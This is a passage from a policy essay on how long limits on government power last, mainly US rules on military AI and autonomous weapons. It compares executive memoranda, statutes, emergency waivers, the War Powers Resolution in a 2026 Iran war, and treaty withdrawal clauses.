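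Trump also ordered an annual review. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the review is meant to keep the directive in step with what AI can do. The case for regular review is fairly strong. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

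But an annual review also removes a protection that counting vetoes misses. Until 2026, an official who wanted to weaken the directive had to put it on the agenda, gather support and explain why the department should reopen a settled policy. Now the directive comes up every year and somebody has to defend keeping the old wording, which makes the rule easier to correct but also easier to weaken.

Members of Congress who disliked the plan could do little about it. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted the judgment of commanders and operators. A week later he had received no reply, NOTUS reported. A Pentagon official told the outlet that a human operator had always been in the loop when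 the military used autonomous capabilities. That may be true of current practice, but Gallego had asked about a rule the department had not yet written.

### What a statute would add

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The provision carries no penalty, but because it is law, a president cannot remove it by memorandum.

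Congress has also required the Pentagon, through the act for fiscal 2024, to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* adds a similar duty for waivers. These laws leave the directive's content to the Pentagon. They ensure that legislators learn of a change and can object, but give them no power to stop it.

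In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's human-judgment requirement and review process into statute. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a means of intervening or shutting them down, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

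According to NOTUS, the text would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. So at least two of the nine prohibitions that Trump rescinded would return in some form, and this time three veto players would have to agree to remove them.

The restored limits would be narrower, though. Biden's framework required human involvement in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out, which would cover some of the warning and analysis that comes before an order. The Senate wording covers the decision itself. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out. Liang also found the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills.

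The draft's AI provisions came mostly from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, yet the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the basic text. This suggests that the parties agree more than their public quarrels imply. The same draft also strongly endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so legislators who want more of these weapons could vote for it along with those who fear them.

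The House committee's version would tell the Pentagon to update its directive while considering many of the same issues, but would leave the content to the department. If the final act followed the House version, a single person would still be able to weaken the limits. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate language would become law. The matter was still undecided on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include robust guardrails in the act.

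Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that possible revisions to it did not worry him much because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could make a difference by requiring in law that humans make the decision to use force. These views are consistent because the military's interest in reliable weapons gives it a reason to keep testing them, but a much weaker reason to preserve human judgment once a machine is as reliable as a person.

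Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than six decades, which makes it a good vehicle both for enacting limits that could not pass alone and for later removing them. A single line deep in a later act could repeal the nuclear clause, and to stop it, a legislator would have to vote against a bill that also authorizes military pay.

### Landmines and face recognition

AI limits are too recent to show what happens over several changes of government, but American policy on antipersonnel landmines has a record of nearly thirty years. Mines are also a fair comparison because, once laid, they kill whoever steps on them without any further human decision, though the 2023 directive on autonomy excludes them from its scope.

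The United States never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. In 1998 President Bill Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives. George W. Bush dropped the goal in 2004. Barack Obama announced in 2014 that the United States would follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except the Korean Peninsula, and Donald Trump cancelled that policy in January 2020. Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. In December 2025 the Washington Post reported a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed it again.

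Every change of party in the White House since Clinton has changed the policy, and lately the changes have come sooner. Trump took three years to cancel Obama's limits, Biden took 17 months to restore them, and the second Trump administration took about 11 months to remove them again. A foreign government watching this would reasonably expect an American presidential policy to last only as long as one party holds the White House.

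American use of antipersonnel mines changed much less than American policy on them. Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the end of Biden's term, the only known use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The armed forces had little need for the mines, so the limits were easy to keep and removing them made little difference. When a need did arise, in November 2024, Biden set aside his own policy and approved the transfer of mines to Ukraine.

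Legislatures can undo limits just as quickly. Virginia's legislature barred local and campus police from using facial recognition from July 2021 unless a later statute expressly authorized it. Such a statute took effect one year later. It allowed police to use the technology for listed purposes, required the software to score highly for accuracy in federal testing, and barred police from relying on a match to establish probable cause for an arrest.

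Republicans won the governorship and the lower house between the two laws, but that change alone does not explain the looser law. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Surovell, was a Democrat, and Democrats still controlled the state senate. They could have blocked the law but no longer wanted to.

The New Orleans city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after murders rose and a new council was elected, it voted 4 to 2 to let detectives request searches when investigating violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that city police had meanwhile been receiving live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras, a practice that the looser rules did not appear to allow.

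| Limit | Form | In force | Who ended or loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Oct 2023 to Jan 2025 (under 15 months) | New president |
| NSM-25 and its framework | Presidential memorandum | Oct 2024 to June 2026 (19 months) | New president |
| Obama's landmine policy | Presidential policy | Sept 2014 to Jan 2020 (over 5 years) | New president |
| Biden's landmine policy | Presidential policy | June 2022 to Dec 2025 (about 3½ years) | New defence secretary |
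| Virginia's police ban | State statute | July 2021 to July 2022 (12 months) | New legislature |
| New Orleans's police ban | City ordinance | Dec 2020 to July 2022 (19 months) | New council |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon directive | From Nov 2012 (over 13 years by the order to rewrite it) | New president ordered a rewrite |

The limit with the fewest vetoes lasted longest, and a statute lasted the shortest time. Most of these cases are known because someone reversed the limit, so they cannot show how often statutes fail. They do show that a limit's legal form gives little protection when everyone comes to want it broken at the same time. Rising murder rates brought city councillors of different views to that point, and a war that the enemy's drones were winning could bring Congress there too.

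Vetoes protect a limit best when a new leader wants it gone but others with power want to keep it. This describes June 2026 rather well, when members of both parties on the Senate committee were writing limits into law in the same week that the president signed them away.

### Do promises to other states last longer?

Military alliances provide more evidence on what happens when a new leader inherits a promise. In 2009 the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel published *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, a statistical study of whether states were more likely to violate twentieth-century alliances after a change of leader. Their main refinement was to separate new leaders who drew support from the same groups in society as their predecessors from those with a different base. A president who succeeds a party colleague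 has a similar base, while a general who overthrows an elected government usually has a different one.

States were more likely to violate their alliances when a new leader relied on different supporters than the last, but mainly if they were not democracies. In democracies, a change of leadership had little effect on whether the state kept its alliances. Leeds and her colleagues attributed the difference to democratic institutions, which make it harder for new leaders to change foreign policy abruptly to suit their supporters.

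This seems to conflict with the American record on AI and landmines, in which a democracy changed course at nearly every change of party. The difference is probably in the instruments, because democratic institutions can slow a new leader only when the leader has to go through them. An American alliance normally rests on a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approved, and it brings foreign bases, joint commands and allies who complain loudly. NSM-25 rested on one signature and had no foreign parties.

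The finding is also relevant to China's side of the Lima statement. Xi has led China since 2012, so the risk that a successor will drop the commitment has so far been lower there than in the United States. But few people in China could stop Xi from dropping it himself, and the study's results are a reason to worry about what would happen if a successor came to power with the support of a different faction. A Chinese commitment may hold for twenty years and then change without notice, while American commitments tend to change on a known electoral calendar.

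The result may not fully carry over to limits on AI authority, because breaking an alliance is usually visible to everyone, while breaking such a limit is not.

### Why rules on paper hold at all

None of this explains why a statute or a constitution should stop anyone. James Madison dismissed written limits on power as "parchment barriers", and a president with an army could ignore them. *Parchment and Politics*, a 2011 Harvard Law Review article by the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, examines this puzzle. A constitution seems to constrain powerful people only if they obey it when it doesn't suit them, and it is unclear why they would.

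Levinson's answer draws on the same social science that explains ordinary politics. Much of a constitution solves a coordination problem. Americans need to agree on who is president, and a party that dislikes the electoral system is still better off accepting a loss under it than living with two rival governments. Rules also gain strength as parties, careers and whole organizations form around them, because the people involved then have something to lose if the rules go. Finally, a party that expects to lose power one day may accept limits now in return for the same protection later.

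On this account, a rule's legal label matters less than the people and processes that have come to depend on it. An ordinary statute with millions of beneficiaries can be harder to remove than an obscure clause of a constitution. This also helps explain why Directive 3000.09 has lasted. Over a decade the Pentagon built a review process around it, and American diplomats made its phrase about human judgment the centrepiece of their position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as CNAS noted in 2023. Cancelling the directive would have disrupted work that many officials had an interest in keeping. Biden's framework had only 19 months to gain such defenders, and for most of that time a president who wanted it gone was in office.

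Reciprocity between parties supports some AI limits more than others. A party that lets the government use AI to track its critics has to consider that the other party will inherit the system, so both have a selfish reason to keep a ban on such tracking. That reason is weaker for autonomous weapons, because their targets are mostly foreigners who will never hold office in Washington. If a limit on these weapons needs reciprocity, it has to come from other states.

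Investments can also build opposition to limits. The Senate's 2027 draft would restrict autonomous weapons by law, but it would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, with its own training, doctrine and forces. Within a few years that command would have officers, contractors and friendly legislators with reasons to resist tighter limits. The draft gives the job of checking the weapons in realistic conditions to a Pentagon office that, according to Liang, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. If Levinson is right, whether the limits last may depend more on the budgets of the command and that office than on the wording of the act.

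### Should a government be able to bind the next one?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks it is misleading to compare entrenched rules to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. In the 1999 book *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron accepts that a person can bind a later self without losing any freedom worth having. A drinker who hands over the car keys at the start of the evening, for example, knows what is right and fears only that alcohol will cloud their judgment.

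Waldron then imagines a woman who has wavered for years about religion. She settles on a faith, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. She has changed her mind about a hard question with her judgment intact, so a friend who refuses is taking one side in an argument she is having with herself. Waldron thinks entrenched constitutional rights usually resemble this case. Citizens disagree in good faith about what rights require, and a rule that locks in one generation's answer gives that answer a permanent advantage rather than protecting citizens from temptation.

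The objection is strong in the case of AI. When the Trump administration replaced NSM-25, it argued that the old rules slowed the armed forces while rivals moved ahead. It did not describe the change as giving in to temptation, and a reasonable voter could agree with its argument.

Binding later majorities is easier to justify for some limits than for others. Stephen Holmes argues that inherited constitutions can protect democratic deliberation, and this defence fits a ban on using AI to track people for their political speech. Limits on nuclear launch can be defended on different grounds, because a country can repeal a rule that proves too strict but cannot undo an accidental nuclear war. Neither defence applies to a rule against inferring emotions from faces, so a later majority that wants to revise it has as good a claim as the one that wrote it.

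Waldron mainly objects to arrangements that let judges overrule elected legislatures, and much of his work defends what legislatures do when they debate a question in public and then vote. A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum without any such debate or vote. By that standard, an ordinary statute is better than both a constitutional ban and a directive, because a later Congress can repeal it, but only after its members vote on the record. Under NSPM-11, by contrast, officials were to put the rules on the most sensitive uses of AI into an annex that most voters will never read.

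## Emergency exceptions

Many limits contain an escape clause that lets the state suspend the rule in stated circumstances, so an official who finds a limit inconvenient does not always need to repeal it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has one for "urgent military need". The American constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during a rebellion or invasion.

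Niccolò Machiavelli thought it more dangerous for a republic to have no emergency exceptions than to have them, though critics often treat such clauses as loopholes. In the *Discourses on Livy*, written in the early sixteenth century, he praised the Roman republic's practice of appointing a dictator in an emergency. He argued that in a grave enough crisis, a republic without some such office must either keep its laws and perish or break them to survive, and that once it has broken them for a good purpose, someone will later break them for a bad one.

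The Romans also made the exception hard to abuse. A consul named the dictator, so nobody could appoint himself, and the dictator's term lasted six months at most. The arrangement worked for about three centuries and then fell out of use. The general Sulla revived the office in 82 BC with an army behind him and no time limit, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

### What a suspension should cost

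In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the economist Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than ministers do. The government can still overrule the banker, but it takes a fixed loss if it does. Lohmann found that this loss should be above zero but not prohibitive. In normal times the banker can ignore the government, because overruling isn't worth the loss. In a severe shock the banker gives way just far enough that the government has no reason to overrule, so the exception changes policy without anyone invoking it.

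Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments that agree to cut tariffs don't know when a surge of imports will make a domestic industry's demand for protection politically irresistible. An escape clause lets a government raise tariffs temporarily and then return to the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner showed that agreements with such a clause are easier to reach and last longer, provided that governments face a penalty for using it.

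Suppose a state would gain 5 by breaking a limit on military AI in nineteen years out of twenty and 200 in the other, when it is at war, and that its expected loss from a breach (p × C) is 120. Suppose also that an open breach ends the limit, because rivals stop believing in it and drop their own. A state that lawfully suspends the limit instead loses k and can return to it later.

| Price of suspension (k) | Ordinary year (gain 5) | War year (gain 200) |
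|---|---|---|
| No clause | Keeps the limit | Breaks it openly (200 − 120 = 80) |
| 2 | Suspends it (5 − 2 = 3) | Suspends it (200 − 2 = 198) |
| 50 | Keeps the limit | Suspends it (200 − 50 = 150), then returns |
| 150 | Keeps the limit | Breaks it openly, because breach costs only 120 |

Without an emergency clause, the limit collapses in the first war. If each year carries an independent 5% chance of war, the limit has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. With a clause that imposes a penalty of 50 for suspending the limit, the state suspends it on average one year in twenty, and rivals benefit from its restraint in the other nineteen. A penalty of 2 is so low that the state suspends the limit every year, and a penalty of 150 is so high that the clause has no effect.

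In this example, then, k has to be above 5 and below 120. Within that range, nobody has to judge whether an emergency is genuine. A government can call anything an emergency, but it will not give up 50 to gain 5. This is useful for limits on military AI because outsiders rarely know enough to check a government's claim that it had no choice.

Keeping k in the right range is hard because the gains change. If better AI raises the gain in an ordinary year from 5 to 60, a k of 50 is no longer a deterrent, and k has to rise above 60. Once the ordinary gain passes 120, no value of k works, because the state would rather break the limit openly than keep it, even in peacetime.

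Someone also has to penalize a state for using an emergency exception. In trade, the exporting countries harmed by the exception can do this. President George W. Bush put emergency tariffs on imported steel in March 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union threatened to retaliate with tariffs on American goods, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, well before their planned end. A limit on military AI lacks this kind of enforcement in wartime, because an enemy that is already fighting has few additional penalties to threaten.

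### Emergencies that never end

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that the United States was still formally under four national emergencies, the oldest of which Franklin Roosevelt had declared during the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president now has to declare an emergency publicly and name the laws it activates, and the declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. As first written, the act also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that a president cannot veto.

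The Supreme Court removed that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House of Representatives had voted to overrule immigration officials who let Jagdish Chadha remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa. The court held that Congress can change someone's legal position only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) sets out the consequences for war powers. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto that resolution, and the veto stands if just over a third of either house supports it.

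Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions and the emergency continued. The 1976 act requires the House to deal with a resolution to end an emergency within a fixed number of calendar days. In March 2025, to protect Trump's new emergency tariffs, the Republican leaders of the House passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for certain tariff resolutions.

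The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University that tracks US national emergency declarations, has listed more than forty in force at once, most of them supporting economic sanctions. The oldest is Jimmy Carter's declaration of November 1979 over the hostages in Iran, which every later president has renewed. A 1976 law requires Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, but Congress went more than forty years without voting on whether to end one.

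Courts have been more willing to decide what an emergency power covers than whether an emergency exists. Trump's 2025 tariffs rested on emergency declarations about fentanyl and the trade deficit, and on a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports in an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this law does not authorize tariffs, but it left the declarations in place. Trump announced a replacement the same day under a 1974 trade law. The 1977 law had set no ceiling on tariffs, while the 1974 law caps them at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling came about a year after the first of the 2025 tariffs, by which time the government had collected more than $100 billion.

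### Do emergencies damage democracies?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, so if the chance of erosion in a normal year were 4%, it would be 7% in a year under an emergency.

The figure does not show that emergency powers cause the damage. Insurgencies and economic collapses lead governments to declare emergencies and also weaken democracies directly. A leader who already plans to sideline the courts may also declare an emergency as the first step. The cause matters less to a foreign government deciding whether to rely on a promise, because an emergency is still a sign that the promiser's domestic restraints may soon weaken.

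Human rights treaties contain the closest international equivalent of an escape clause. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government facing a public emergency can "derogate", or suspend certain rights, if it notifies the other parties. It can never suspend others, such as the right not to be tortured. In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss assembled global data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007 to find out which governments derogate.

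Hafner-Burton and her colleagues found that the states that formally derogated from human rights treaties were mostly stable democracies and countries whose courts or voters could hold the executive to account. They explain derogation as a way for governments to gain time to deal with a crisis. A formal derogation tells judges and voters at home that the suspension is lawful and temporary, and a government that fears neither has little reason to file one. Some countries nevertheless derogated repeatedly, which suggests that the consequences were too mild to deter them.

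If the same holds for AI, a state that openly invokes an exception to one of its limits may deserve more trust than a state that never does. The first state has to answer to someone for the exception, while the second may be either keeping its limit or ignoring it.

### The sixty-day clock in the Iran war

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often send forces into combat without asking. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, puts a deadline on this exception. It requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days of that report unless Congress authorizes the fighting. They can take up to 30 more days if they need it to withdraw troops safely. Fighting can also continue past the deadline if Congress extends it by law or is physically unable to meet, as the Congressional Research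 Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* explains.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, so the 60-day deadline fell on 1 May. That day, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because American and Iranian forces had exchanged no fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) lists the facts that made this hard to believe. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April it fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. On 4 May the United States launched an operation with more than 100 vessels and 15,000 service members to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces reportedly attacked the operation more than ten times in two days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the operation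 "separate and distinct" from the war.

The administration could more simply have rejected the law as unconstitutional or claimed the extra 30 days, as Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* points out. Instead it adapted an argument earlier presidents had used, that a pause in the fighting stops the clock and any new fighting starts another. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing". President Biden relied on the argument for repeated air strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

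At a session for congressional staff that Brookings summarized in *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, the lawyer Tess Bridgeman argued that the clock had never stopped. She also noticed that Trump conceded in his letter the date hostilities began, which presidents of both parties have avoided doing.

Congress voted repeatedly on resolutions to end or restrict the war, and the balance shifted around the time the deadline passed.

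| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 |
| 30 April | Senate | 47 | 50 |
| 19 May (procedural vote) | Senate | 50 | 47 |
| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| September | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| November | Senate | 48 | 51 |

Senator Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, changed sides on 30 April because, she said, fighting past the deadline would be unlawful. Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) reported that by 23 June she was one of four Republicans who voted with the Democrats. Besides the missed deadline, Anderson attributes the shift to the war's growing unpopularity and to the defeat of several sitting Republicans by Trump-backed challengers, which left the losers with less reason to stay loyal.

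The June vote was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution. Under *Chadha* it had no binding force, and a White House official dismissed it as insignificant, according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*. Congress' order, *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), also exempts forces needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack, provided that the president respects the 60-day clock.

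American strikes resumed on 7 July. Trump notified Congress about a week later, which on the administration's theory opened a new 60-day window (The Straits Times, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). Finucane and Bridgeman called this a further disregard of constitutional limits and urged Congress to act more firmly (*How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, 2026). The second window closed in early September. Later that month the Senate rejected another war powers resolution by one vote (The National, *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers*, 2026). In November it rejected one that the House had passed, even though Republicans were frustrated with the war after losing ground in the midterm elections (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, 2026).

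The 60-day clock did not end the war, and letting a ceasefire reset it weakened the limit further. If a ceasefire counts as an ending, a president can fight for 59 days, stop for a few weeks and begin again.

Anderson still thinks the law has some effect. Administrations try to look compliant, by reinterpreting the text and adjusting the pace of operations, because open defiance would raise the risk that a court steps in. They also need money from Congress. In May Anderson expected a request for nearly $100 billion for the Iran war, and a legislator who is asked to fund a war past its legal deadline has a respectable reason to attach conditions. Something similar happened in Trump's first term, when opponents of American involvement in Yemen's war could not override his veto but later put some restrictions into defence legislation that he needed.

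Bridgeman suggested shortening the 60-day period, defining "hostilities" and giving someone a clear right to sue. She thought such reforms might win more votes if they took effect only after a delay, because legislators would not know which party's president they were restraining.

### Can law bind a president in a crisis?

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts cannot restrain a modern president in an emergency. Crises move quickly, and the executive branch has most of the information and staff. Congress therefore hands over broad powers, as it did after the attacks of September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2008, and judges defer until the danger has passed. Posner and Vermeule regard the War Powers Resolution and the National Emergencies Act as failures, and their argument implies that time limits on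 emergency powers would not do much.

They think politics still restrains presidents, mainly through elections and public opinion. A president the public distrusts gets less done, so a well-intentioned president has a reason to accept restraints voluntarily, for example by appointing members of the other party or an independent commission. This is close to Fearon's idea of tying hands, with voters as the audience.

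Critics reply that Posner and Vermeule separate law from politics too sharply. Richard Pildes argued in *Law and the President* (2012) that presidents suffer politically when they appear to act unlawfully, and that this happens only because officials and voters care about the law. In *Binding the Executive* (2012), Aziz Huq pointed to Barack Obama's failure to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay. Congress blocked the closure with statutory restrictions on spending and transfers, and Obama largely complied.

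The tariff ruling is evidence against the strongest version of Posner and Vermeule's claim, because the court struck down one of the president's central policies while the declared emergency was still in force. But a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was hardly a crisis in their sense, and the judges could rule without fear of losing a war. Iran is the closer parallel for limits on military AI. No court stopped the fighting there, and the law's main visible effect was on a few votes in Congress.

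Even those votes support Pildes on one point. Collins could say exactly when the president had broken the rule because it contained a date, but a promise of "human control" gives a wavering legislator no such clear test.

### The waiver for urgent military need

Using the exception in the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons is much easier than arguing with Congress for sixty days. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment share these reviews with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In cases of "urgent military need," any of these four reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews.

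The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review afterwards. But a waiver lifts only the requirement for senior review. The weapon must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and go through testing, although senior reviewers no longer have to check that it meets these requirements.

The Pentagon dealt with the most predictable emergency differently. A ship or base under missile attack may have no time for a person to approve each shot. The directive permanently exempts weapons that defend such places against sudden or massed attacks, as long as a human operator supervises them and they target objects, such as incoming missiles, not people. This is a better way to handle a foreseeable crisis, since officials set the limits in peacetime and nobody has to claim an emergency.

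Outsiders know little about how often the Pentagon uses the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this meant either that no programme had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver. For years Congress had no routine way to tell which explanation was correct.

That changed with the US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The secretary of defense must tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days of issuing it, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The duty also covers "any successor directive", so it will still apply after the rewrite that Trump ordered in June 2026. The Pentagon must also report every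 year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed (Congressional Research Service (2026)).

Much of a modern war can pass within the 30 days allowed for notifying Congress of a waiver. If the deputy secretary had signed one on the day the Iran war began, the notice would have been due on 30 March, eight days before the ceasefire that ended the war's first phase.

Some members of the House want to make the requirement for human judgment harder to waive. One amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in 2026 would turn the requirement into a statutory prohibition. The secretary could waive it only after determining that an imminent threat to national security required this, and would have to notify Congress within five days. Another, from Tokuda (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Hawaii, would make the waiver depend on a report to the defence committees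 describing the scenario, the reason, and how the Pentagon would monitor the weapon and limit accidental harm.

Tokuda's design is better because the secretary must report before using the exception. But for a department with thousands of lawyers and staff officers, a report is probably a small burden, closer to a price of 2 than to a price of 50. It would become a serious burden only if the committees read it and made the secretary answer for it in public, which they may be reluctant to do during a war.

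The European Union's ban on live facial recognition by police shows how a rule can make emergency exceptions harder to abuse. In the cases where the AI Act allows the technology, police need permission from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases they can start first, but they must ask for permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. This means an outside body judges whether the emergency was real, and police lose most of what they gained if it rejects their claim.

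Armies cannot easily copy this arrangement, because an air strike cannot be undone. Escape clauses also work best when a state can go back to where it was, which is harder for an army. A government can lower a tariff in a day, but an army that has fought for months without human approval of each target will have retrained its crews, reassigned the people who approved targets and perhaps provoked its enemy into the same change.

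Nuclear launch is the hardest case. The clause agreed in Lima has no exception, so a severe enough alert would put the promise at risk. Adding an exception would be worse, because it could only cover the emergency the rule was made for, and after a nuclear exchange there might be nobody left to impose a penalty. A nuclear state can still reduce what it would gain from breaking the rule. Missile submarines are likely to survive a first strike, so a president who has them can wait for better information and loses much less by leaving the decision to a person.

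## Withdrawal from treaties

A suspended limit comes back into force, so a government that wants to end it permanently has to repeal it or, if it made the promise to other states in a treaty, leave the treaty. Most modern treaties let members leave lawfully. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) criticizes scholars for not distinguishing leaving a treaty from breaking it. States often break treaties in secret, but a state that leaves has to announce it. Once its notice period ends, the other members cannot take it to the treaty's tribunal for ignoring the rules or impose the treaty's penalties.

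Lawful exit therefore removes much of the punishment (C) that deters a state from breaking its commitment. A state that leaves still loses its say in how members interpret and amend the rules. It also remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving (Helfer 2010, *Exiting Custom*).

### What a withdrawal clause contains

Most withdrawal clauses set a notice period. Six months is usual in arms control, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three and NATO's founding treaty a year. The notice period gives the other members time to persuade the departing state to stay or prepare for its absence. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June with one day left. In January 2003 it revived the old notice, counted the days served before the suspension, and said its withdrawal would take effect the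 next day. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Few withdrawal clauses require a reason, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let a party leave if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests", and the party had to tell the other side what those events were. But the departing party also decided whether the events were extraordinary enough, so in practice it only had to put its case in writing, which critics could then dispute.

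Some treaties on the conduct of war also prevent a state from withdrawing during a war. A state at war can give notice that it is leaving the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians, but the notice takes effect only after peace has been made and the people the conventions protect have gone home.

A few treaties have no exit clause. The law of treaties presumes that members cannot leave these unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Some states have left anyway, including the Soviet Union and its allies, which left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, and Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965. Helfer found that such states usually returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had never left, often paying some of the dues they had missed.

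### Why negotiators leave the door open

Helfer describes a trade-off between getting states to join a treaty and keeping them in it. Suppose a government sees a four-in-five chance that a limit on autonomous weapons will benefit it by 10, and a one-in-five chance that circumstances will change and the limit will leave it 60 worse off. If it can never leave, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 and stays out. If it can leave after losing only 10, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and joins.

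A treaty that is easy for a state to leave is also easy for its rivals to leave, so it can rely less on their promises. Helfer notes that members who fear a partner will quit have less reason to spend money on complying. The effect could be worse for a limit on military AI. An army that thinks its rival may leave in six months will keep an automated system ready to switch on instead of retiring it, which also makes it much easier for its own government to leave.

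A strict withdrawal clause deters governments that never meant to comply from joining. But if it is too strict, Helfer warns, states may fail to agree at all, or may agree and then cheat when complying becomes more burdensome. *The Continent of International Law* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, analysed a random sample of more than two hundred treaties and found that governments tailor such provisions to the problem at hand, though lawyers had often assumed they copied standard text. If Koremenos is right, AI negotiators could borrow less from existing treaties than they might hope, because few of those treaties dealt with something that changes as fast.

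### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member. This concentration suggests that a few treaties turned out badly for many of their members. The rate of withdrawal relative to ratification held steady or fell slightly over the period.

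Many of the exits in these figures are administrative. In some organizations, a state that ratifies a revised convention automatically withdraws from the old one, and this counts as an exit even though the state is as committed as before. On the other hand, Helfer's database leaves out threats to withdraw, including those that got the state what it wanted.

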